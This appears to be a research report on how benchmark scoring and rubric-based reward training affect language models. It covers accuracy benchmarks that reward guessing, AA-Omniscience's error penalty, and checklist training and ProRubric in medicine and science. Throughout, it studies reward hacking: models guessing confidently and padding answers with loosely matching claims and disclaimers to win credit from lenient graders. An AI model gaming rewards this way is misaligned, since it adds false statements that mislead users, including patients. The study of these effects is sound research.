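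Post-training could then teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, but developers who choose between models by accuracy will favor the ones that guess. Adding a separate test of honesty changes little, because guessing still scores higher on all the other benchmarks. The preprint contrasts this with models' habit of opening replies with "Certainly", which one test is enough to fix because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other benchmarks.

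A survey of ten leaderboard benchmarks found that only WildBench gives any credit for "I don't know". The other nine include multiple-choice exams such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA, mathematics problems, the software repairs of SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. They also include IFEval, which asks for text that obeys rules such as avoiding commas, so "I don't know" would rarely be a sensible reply there.

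WildBench uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. Kalai and colleagues don't accept this as a substitute for a penalty, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

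### Two models with similar accuracy

OpenAI's o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini show how much an accuracy score can leave out. Kalai and colleagues tested both models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked each question once on its own and once with a note telling the model to make its best guess because only right answers earned credit.

| Model | Instruction | Right | No answer | Wrong |
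|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 63.2% | 20.8% |
| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 2.6% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | guess if unsure | 21.8% | 1.5% | 76.7% |
| o4-mini | guess if unsure | 20.2% | 0.4% | 79.3% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but its error rate is 56 points higher. A penalty of 0.1 points per error would be enough to put GPT-5-mini ahead. OpenAI's announcement of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gave similar figures from an earlier test, with error rates of 26% for the newer model and 75% for o4-mini.

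When told to guess, GPT-5-mini became slightly more accurate than o4-mini. The share of questions it attempted rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only 5.8. The extra guesses were therefore right about 9% of the time, so abstaining made sense unless the penalty for wrong answers was almost zero.

### Putting the penalty in the question

The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes adding a confidence target to existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench. Each question would include the penalty for a mistake and an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence exceeds a given threshold. The journal version calls this an "open rubric" and mostly uses an equivalent rule, in which abstaining earns partial credit.

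Developers are unlikely to agree on one penalty for wrong answers that suits every use, but a benchmark can use several, even arbitrary ones, if it tells the model which penalty applies. A single model can then do best under all of them by adjusting when it answers and when it says "I don't know". If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers only when fairly sure will do better under some penalties, and one that guesses more often will do better under others.

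Kalai and colleagues tried this with four leading models and a simple check against hallucination, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The net score in the table is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 per error.

| Model | Accuracy, no penalty stated | Same, with check | Net score, no penalty stated | Net score, penalty stated | Same, with check |
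|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every net score, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Stating the penalty helped even without the check, by 3 to 20 points, whereas it barely changed the behavior of most of the older models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested. The four models were still overconfident. Without the check, all of them had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 and would have done better by refusing every question.

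The paper also reports a gain of one or two points when the stated penalty is zero, but with a different check, which picks the better of two answers and never abstains. Abstaining still cannot raise a score under accuracy scoring.

### A benchmark that subtracts for errors

In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released a benchmark with a penalty built in. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, among them law, health and software engineering. The headline score, first called the Omniscience Index and now the net score, runs from −100 to 100:

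net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

Refusing costs nothing, so the break-even confidence is 50%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. It also reports a hallucination rate with an unusual denominator:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

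This is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right, not by the number it answered.

In late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy but came third on net score. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score but wasn't in the top three for accuracy. The next table includes both published figures and figures calculated from the two formulas, which are marked "about".

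| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Partly right or not attempted | about 37% | about 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |

Fable's hallucination rate looks alarming partly because the model answers so many questions correctly. If it also correctly answered the 10% of questions that it now skips or gets partly right, the rate would rise to 100% without any new errors.

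### Refusing more and choosing a penalty

A model can avoid penalties by refusing to answer, which is a fair objection to the hallucination rate. In an earlier ranking from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in late 2026, at 4%, but was outside the top three on net score, which means it got fewer than half of the questions right.

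It is harder to do well on the net score by refusing, since a model that refuses every question gets zero. Only four of 40 models scored above zero at launch, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, so refusing every question would have matched or beaten the other 36. The leaders now score around 50, so a model can't reach the top without knowing a lot.

Abstaining more often can also lower a net score. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, had 11 models list the information a question required, rate their confidence in each item, and answer only if the average was at least 0.9. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9%, but right answers fell from 86.9% to about 79%, so the net score (right minus wrong) dropped from 74 to 70. About two-thirds of the abstentions replaced right answers, so this much caution raises the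 net score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least about twice the credit for a right one.

A penalty of 1 is itself a choice, and not an obviously correct one. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. They also note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without giving numbers. The choice affects who wins. Here are the two leading models' approximate scores under other penalties, assuming their answers stayed the same:

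| Penalty per error | Break-even confidence | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 50% | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 90% | 18 | −130 |

The models tie when the penalty for a wrong answer is roughly half a point. Fable is the better choice for brainstorming quiz answers that someone will check, and Carbon is better for looking up drug doses. Either model might behave differently if the question stated the penalty, which is the argument for open rubrics. But Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold in ordinary requests. A model could learn to obey stated penalties and still guess when none is stated.

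### Signs of change in 2026

Some evaluations have changed. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which uses the same kind of net score. Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to version 4.0 of its widely followed overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, and removed MMLU-Pro, one of the nine benchmarks that give abstention no credit. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* says the overhaul was a response to tests that had become too easy, so the incentive to guess may not have been the reason. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also covers AA-Omniscience. The previous year's edition said that hallucination benchmarks were struggling to gain wide use.

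The Intelligence Index scores accuracy and hallucination separately instead of using the net score. In version 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 10.3 index points this way and Claude Fable 5.1 about 8.4, so the index does reward caution. But a model that refused every question would get 5 points, the same as one that answered everything and got half right. Other tests, with a combined weight of 45%, are graded pass or fail, so a failed attempt scores the same as giving up.

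Models have changed as well. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 on the original Omniscience Index in November 2025. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 33, although Artificial Analysis put its accuracy at 55%, one point lower than its predecessor's, so almost all of the gain came from fewer wrong answers. xAI's models changed in the same way. When the index launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Grok 4 first for accuracy and attributed Anthropic's lead on the index to a low hallucination rate. In its later ranking, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. Anthropic's models changed in the opposite way. Fable 5.1 ranked first on accuracy but had a much higher hallucination rate than Google's models, though on a revised set of questions.

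None of this shows that the benchmark caused the changes. Developers publish their benchmark scores but seldom explain how they affected training or the choice of a final model. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini before AA-Omniscience existed, despite the model's lower SimpleQA accuracy, so even then it was not choosing models on accuracy scores alone.

Artificial Analysis compared scores on its public and private questions to check whether developers had trained on the published answers. Across 86 models, scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions, so developers don't seem to have done this. The comparison can't detect training that makes a model more cautious in general, because that would raise both scores.

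## Checklist training in medicine and science: fuller answers, more errors

AA-Omniscience can subtract a point for a wrong answer because each of its questions has a single correct answer. A question about a patient's symptoms may need a page of advice, which can be partly right and partly wrong, so developers often grade such answers with checklists. Many checklists give credit for each useful item an answer covers but subtract little for mistakes. When researchers at the data company Scale AI trained a model on such checklists, its answers became fuller but contained more false claims.

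### Scoring item by item or as a whole

Gunjal and colleagues, also at Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. They compared item-by-item scoring, which uses a weighted sum, with whole-list scoring, in which the grader gives a single overall rating. In item-by-item scoring, Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, Important ones 0.7, Optional ones 0.3, and avoided pitfalls 0.9.

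One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man in the first four hours of treatment for severe acidosis, an excess of acid in the blood. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly can be harmful. The table applies the training weights to two made-up answers. One gives the recommended dose in a single line, and the other works through the formula and recommends the full 780.

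| Criterion | Weight | One line, 150 mEq | Full working, 780 mEq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | no | no |
| Shows the steps to 780, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | no | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe and needs cautious treatment | 0.3 | no | yes |
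| Avoids recommending the full amount without mentioning the risks | 0.9 | yes | no |
| **Reward** | | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The unsafe answer scores slightly higher. A grader that rates the answer using the whole list can mark that answer down much further for the wrong dose. This may help explain why whole-list scoring did best overall in the team's tests. It raised scores on the medical test HealthBench by up to 31% compared with training on a rating given without a checklist.

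The checklists also worked better when the model writing them had a reference answer. On a 1,000-prompt part of HealthBench, whole-list training scored 35.9% with these checklists and 32.0% with checklists written without reference answers. Training without a checklist, where the grader compared each answer with the reference, scored about the same as the latter (31.7%).

### HealthBench and its negative points

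OpenAI released HealthBench, a medical test, in 2025. For its 5,000 conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026). The weighted sum for a conversation can be negative if the answer has enough faults.

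Negative points don't always discourage saying too much. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reprints some criteria for grading answers to a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. Direct instructions for relieving the strain and improving posture earn 9 points. An answer loses 5 points if it does not advise seeking professional help for worsening headaches, tingling or weakness. A model can avoid that penalty by writing more.

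Gunjal and colleagues' instructions for writing pitfalls have the same feature. Each pitfall must begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and the "Does not mention" pitfalls also penalize omissions. When the team removed all pitfalls from training, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect this is because models are not good at predicting which mistakes matter when they write rubrics. Another reason could be that pitfalls about omissions overlap with the positive criteria. HealthBench may also be a poor test of the effect of pitfalls, since it gives most of its weight to things an answer should contain.

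### Separating grader error from rubric design

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues, three of whom had worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, published a study of how checklist training affects a model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, twice in medicine and twice in science, using a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in each field. The machine-written rubrics came from a collection called RubricHub. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the panel the team had used to compare graders, judged the results but were not used in training.

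A rising reward can hide grader error or a flawed rubric, and the team tested for each separately. To find grader error, they had the panel and the training grader mark the same answers against the same criteria, using the same formula to combine the marks, so that any difference in score came from the grader. To find flaws in the rubric, they had the panel compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without. If the panel prefers the trained model only when it uses the rubric, the fault is in the rubric and a better grader won't fix it.

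The panel is an imperfect reference. Against human experts' marks, its members scored 79 to 81 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 100. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 80, and the weak one, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The panel members agreed with one another on 95% to 97% of criteria, so they may share some mistakes. However, the test against experts' marks used other rubrics and answers from older models, so it is only weak evidence of how reliable the panel was on the trained model's answers.

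### Credit for claims the answer never made

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Field | Weak grader, start to end of training | Strong grader, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

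This share can rise because false credits become more common or because real improvements run out. Both seem to have happened in the medical run with the weak grader. The panel's score for the model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's score for the same model kept rising, so a growing share of the credit it gave must have been false.

Larger models had the same problem. With 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the rejected share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel gave the larger models higher scores. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar pattern with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. On a hard subset of HealthBench, its score from a stronger grader peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. They point out that a fixed bias in either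 grader would shift that grader's scores up or down but couldn't make the two sets of scores move in opposite directions. Hiding a random half of each rubric's criteria at every training step raised the stronger grader's late-training scores by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain each of 53,447 wrong credits and then sorted the explanations into six types.

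| What the grader accepted | Share of wrong credits |
|---|---|
| One part of a requirement that has several parts | 32.9% |
| Text on the right topic that lacks the specific claim | 21.1% |
| A claim that the answer only implied | 17.9% |
| A claim without the required reason, contrast or qualification | 16.6% |
| A related but different concept | about 8% |
| Fewer items than the criterion requires | about 3% |

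The most common grading error was giving credit when an answer met only part of a requirement. In the bicarbonate example, one criterion requires the answer to show the steps to 780 mEq and then state the lower dose. A grader that accepted the steps alone would raise the unsafe answer's reward from 0.38 to 0.51.

Of the wrong credits, 39% went to answers that discussed the right topic or implied what the criterion required but didn't state it. Like lenient grading of hedges, this favors vague writing. The strong grader made about one-seventh as many errors as the weak one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions.

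The team also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting the panel. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, had it write answers, and calculated how likely it would be to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The original model could already satisfy most of the medical criteria when the rubric was in its prompt. It scored 0.75, about twice the best score that models trained with the weak grader reached without seeing the rubric.

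### Better with the rubric, worse without it

The strong grader removed most of the grader error, but the trained model still wrote worse answers by other measures. On 500 medical prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its answers with the original model's. Panel members using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

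In the comparison without the rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column shows the same comparison on HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
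| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

In both medicine and science, overall quality fell more with the weak grader than with the strong one. GPT-5.4's ratings dropped by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they dropped by 1.65 and 0.31. Each setting had only one training run, so chance could account for some of these differences.

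The disagreement was smaller on HealthBench. Excluding ties, panel members preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts when judging with the rubric and the original model on 57% when judging without it.

The judges without the rubric were still told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. In effect, they used a different rubric that gave more weight to accuracy and brevity. The reversal therefore shows that the trained model is worse by that standard, which is reasonable for medical advice, though some users might accept a few errors for a more complete answer.

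The scale for factual correctness also counts errors per answer. An answer gets 7 for no errors, 5 for one or two, and 3 for three or four, so a drop of 0.85 is roughly one extra error. Meanwhile, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

### Why extra errors cost so little

To explain the reversal, Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria from the 500 prompts by what the grader has to check. Presence criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format, while absence criteria require it to avoid things such as false statements or invented details.

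| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: specific claims | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Presence: lists and topics | 21.2% | about 29% | about 48% |
| Presence: style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Presence: safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Absence: constraints | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
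| Absence: no incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

Almost half the weight in these rubrics goes to specific claims that the rubric's writer considered correct, but those criteria reward true statements without penalizing false ones. A model can therefore raise its coverage, the weighted share of criteria it satisfies, by adding many plausible statements, some of which may match the criteria. Safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to almost any answer, improved most.

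The prompts have about 26 criteria each, so an average criterion carries 3.9% of the weight, slightly more than all the criteria against incorrect statements combined. A paragraph that satisfies one more average criterion would therefore raise the score even if its errors made the answer fail every check on correctness. Often the errors would not lower the score at all, because an answer with one false statement has already failed a criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements", and further false statements make no difference. The original model already failed nearly two-thirds of the criteria against incorrect statements by weight.

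A presence criterion can directly reward fabrication. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests machine-written rubrics on questions that the available evidence can't settle. In one example, an answer that asserted a probability of exactly 0.0% scored 64 points higher than an honest answer.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked their explanation by following individual prompts through training. As answers to a prompt satisfied more presence criteria, they tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria satisfied (−0.01). This suggests that the trained model makes more errors mainly because it says more. Longer answers had a similar effect on the results of Wu and colleagues' three reward models. An accuracy measure based on the share of true claims could fail to reflect this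 increase in errors, but a patient reading the answer would still encounter more false statements.

These correlations don't establish that the imbalance between presence and absence criteria caused the errors. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing this by changing the weights, and Ryu, Kim and colleagues did this in *Eat Your Precision* (2026), using the same starting model and medical rubrics. Ordinary checklist training again raised the share of presence criteria satisfied, from 20.3% to 35.3%, and lowered the share of absence criteria satisfied, from 40.4% to 37.2%. A judge that wasn't shown the rubric preferred the trained model to the original on only 3.1% of prompts. Raising the weights on absence criteria increased this to 8.5%, but made the result on HealthBench slightly worse.

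This result doesn't rule out missing criteria as the cause, because a larger weight can't penalize a mistake that no criterion describes. Ryu and colleagues had much more success with a reward that also measures how much of an answer is correct and necessary. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets a model make up for omitting the most important advice by satisfying easier criteria.

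## Same criteria, different aggregation: the ProRubric experiments

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) tests whether the weighted sum causes checklist-trained models to answer worse. The researchers kept the wording of the criteria fixed, changed how the marks combine, and retrained the model. In medicine, grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost quality.

### How easy tips make up for a missed decision

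Under a weighted sum, each criterion an answer meets adds a fixed number of points, whatever else the answer gets right or wrong. Suppose one criterion worth 10 points requires an answer to send the patient to hospital, and five criteria worth 2 points each ask for tips such as drinking enough water. An answer that includes all five tips but misses the hospital advice scores the same as one that gives the hospital advice but no tips. The paper calls this compensation. A small model can't reliably decide whether to send the patient to hospital, but it can always add tips, so adding tips is the easier way to raise its reward.

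The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical rubrics from RubricHub, the collection that Mahmoud and colleagues had used. They then scored its answers in two ways:

- Coverage is the score on HealthBench's own criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics.
- Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that reflect a consensus among physicians. These ask whether the answer makes the right decision for this user, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

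The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both. Its agreement with physicians' marks was 0.62 on a scale up to 1, close to the average physician's 0.65.

One test prompt reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The model trained on the weighted sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case. One of them is that the emergency referral shouldn't be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

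### Points only for complete groups

The team's alternative, ProRubric, sorts a checklist into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group:

reward = (sum of the weights of groups in which every criterion holds) ÷ (sum of all groups' weights)

A group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights, ignoring minus signs. A criterion that describes a fault becomes a requirement to avoid that fault.

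If the criteria are independent, a small increase in the chance of meeting one of them raises the expected reward at this rate:

rate = (group's weight ÷ total weight) × chance that all the other criteria in the group hold

This example uses a group of three criteria, each with weight 1, in a rubric whose weights total 10. The last two columns show how much the expected reward rises if the model's chance of meeting a criterion rises by 10 percentage points.

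| Criterion | Current chance | Gain, weighted sum | Gain, all must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user clearly to get emergency care | 20% | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| Names a warning sign | 80% | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Suggests drinking water | 80% | 0.010 | 0.005 |

Grouping almost doubles the reward for improving the emergency advice and halves it for the easy items. The incentive weakens if the model rarely meets any of the criteria in the group. If it has a 20% chance of meeting each of the three, the gain is 0.0012 for each criterion, and only about 6% of sets of eight sampled answers would include one that earns the group's points. GRPO would then seldom have a success to reinforce.

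ProRubric also ends each group's description with a failure clause, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points however good the rest is. These clauses can penalize mistakes that no criterion on the original checklist mentions. Before training, a language model writes the groups and clauses, making each group a short paragraph. The training grader reads the paragraph and gives a single verdict, so the all-must-pass rule is an instruction to the grader rather than a calculation.

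In one training example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turns 32 criteria into four groups: recognizing the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), tests to expect (36) and clear communication (20). The reward still depends on the sum of the groups' points, so an answer that fails to recognize the emergency can earn 75% of it.

### Editing answers to see what pays

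Before training, the team edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward, which ranged from 0 to 100, changed.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
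| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

A paraphrase shifts each reward by about one point, so smaller changes mean little. The weighted sum rewards naming things, and grouping the same criteria stops this. ProRubric also penalizes the needless test.

Deleting the key recommendation lowers the score very little under any of the three rewards, even though ProRubric is meant to protect it. This may be because the untrained model's answers already fail most groups and so have few points to lose. ProRubric also still rewards longer answers. In a comparison on 35 medical answers, adding relevant material that no criterion required raised the weighted sum by 41 points and ProRubric's reward by 49.

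### Results in medicine

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, with each trained version averaged over three runs.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
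| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, scored as a whole | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and lowered appropriateness by 28.1. In a rerun that saved checkpoints during training, more than half of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 of 300 steps. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 points of appropriateness and ProRubric recovered 10.8, and both had higher coverage than the weighted sum.

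Changing the weights didn't help. The team tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and penalized needless tests. This result is discouraging for developers who hope to fix a rubric by giving the important items more points.

Scoring the whole checklist with a single rating, the method that Gunjal and colleagues had found best, did as well as ProRubric, and so did a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group (36.3 for appropriateness and 35.1 for coverage). The experiments therefore don't show that every criterion in a group has to pass. Putting all the criteria into one group gave similar appropriateness but lower coverage, 33.5, and about two-thirds of the sets of sampled answers got identical rewards, which give GRPO no training signal. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness to 34.5. None of the better versions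 scores each criterion separately and adds up the scores.

*AdvancedIF* (2025) gives stronger support for strict rewards. A model trained to follow complex instructions passed 58.1% of test prompts when it was rewarded only for answers that met every criterion, compared with 53.6% when the reward was the fraction of criteria met. But the test also required answers to meet every criterion, which gave the strict reward an advantage.

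Missing criteria also seem to matter. The team added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Appropriateness under the weighted sum rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping achieved, and with ProRubric it rose to 43.1. The team leaves this criterion out of its method because it closely resembles what the appropriateness score measures. Still, the result fits the suspicion of Mahmoud and colleagues that rubrics omit important kinds of failure, and this explanation looks compatible with the one based on aggregation.

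### Why the untrained model stays ahead

No version trained with reinforcement learning matched the untrained model's appropriateness score. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the untrained model scored 62.5, the weighted-sum version 29.5 and ProRubric 45.8. The paper attributes the untrained model's lead partly to conservative answers, which can satisfy the consensus criteria while omitting most of the detail the coverage criteria require. A developer probably wouldn't keep the untrained model for its appropriateness score alone.

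Judge models without a rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric improved on the untrained model. With ties and inconsistent verdicts excluded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers in 67% of comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

The team rules out length as the cause because the version with a lower length limit scored no better than the ordinary weighted sum. But that version still wrote more than twice as much as the untrained model, so the test doesn't show how answers of the original length would score. A comparison in which both models had to answer within 2,048 tokens is better evidence that the combining rule matters apart from length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers to the weighted-sum model's in 83% of decided comparisons.

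Penalizing drift from the starting model can preserve appropriateness but limits coverage. With a strong penalty, ProRubric scored 53.6 for appropriateness and 28.4 for coverage, so it had learned little. A weaker penalty gave 48.0 and 30.5, which may be the better compromise for a developer who cares more about clear decisions than complete answers.

Imitation did better than any of these. The team trained the same model to copy sample answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. Its score on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, fell from 65.2% to 59.5%. The comparison changes both the training method and the data, but it shows that training on answers chosen with a rubric doesn't have to lower appropriateness.

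### Science, dialogue and writing

For other subjects, the team used a different appropriateness score with four general criteria. An answer should address the main request first, fit the user's situation, leave out unhelpful or repeated material, and separate supported claims from uncertain ones. The next table shows how much training changed this score compared with the untrained model.

| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
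|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, as in medicine, changing the combining rule without rewording the criteria achieved most of ProRubric's gain, but in science it achieved less than half. Grouping the original science criteria gained 2.6 points over the weighted sum, and whole-list scoring gained at most 3.2, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. Science criteria often require work such as deriving a threshold energy, so a model can't meet them just by naming things. ProRubric's advantage in science depends on both rewriting and grouping the criteria, and the experiments don't fully separate the two effects.

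Writing improved under the plain weighted sum, though the paper does not establish why. Compensation is therefore not always harmful, and it may matter less when no single criterion determines whether an answer is good.

### What carries over to truthfulness

An answer can be clear and appropriate but wrong about a detail, and the ProRubric team did not count false claims. Some of the physicians' criteria do concern honesty about uncertainty. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) lists responding under uncertainty among HealthBench's seven themes, and 9 of the 34 consensus criteria belong to it, but the team did not report results for those criteria separately.

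The science results suggest that appropriateness can fall without much change in how a model handles uncertainty. On 100 research questions, the weighted-sum model passed the criterion against unhelpful or repeated material 35 to 36 percentage points less often than the untrained model, and the criterion about the user's situation 14 to 18 points less often. These two criteria account for nearly all of the fall in the average, so the pass rate for the criterion about uncertain claims changed by a few points at most.

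MedQA comes closer to measuring accuracy. The untrained model got 65.2% of the questions right, the weighted-sum version 62.6% and the ProRubric version 65.1%. But MedQA is multiple choice, and a model that picks the right options can still make things up in a long answer.

Under a weighted sum, points from other criteria can make up for a failure on truthfulness. The effect of grouping depends on which criteria share a group. In the example of the three clinical trials, the padded list scored 0.8 and the candid answer 0.6 under the weighted sum. The next table shows three ways to sort the same five criteria into two groups, where a group passes only if all its criteria are met. The penalty for inventing a trial is now a requirement not to invent one, worth 2 points.

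| First group | Second group | Padded list | Candid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a real trial; invents none | The other three | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Includes a real trial; invents none; names three trials | The other two | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Names three trials | The other four | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The first arrangement is the obvious choice for a designer who wants to keep accuracy and responsiveness separate, but it gives the padded list the higher score because it still adds the two groups' points together. Under the second, the answers tie, as they did when the scores were multiplied. Only the third gives the candid answer the higher score. Under all three, a model that has no information about any trials still scores higher by inventing three than by refusing, because a refusal gets no points.

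Grouping also makes a grader's mistakes more harmful, because wrongly crediting one criterion can earn the points for a whole group. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested how often graders make such mistakes by taking 1,000 answers and deleting the content that a criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave 82% of the credits it had given before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini still gave 70%.

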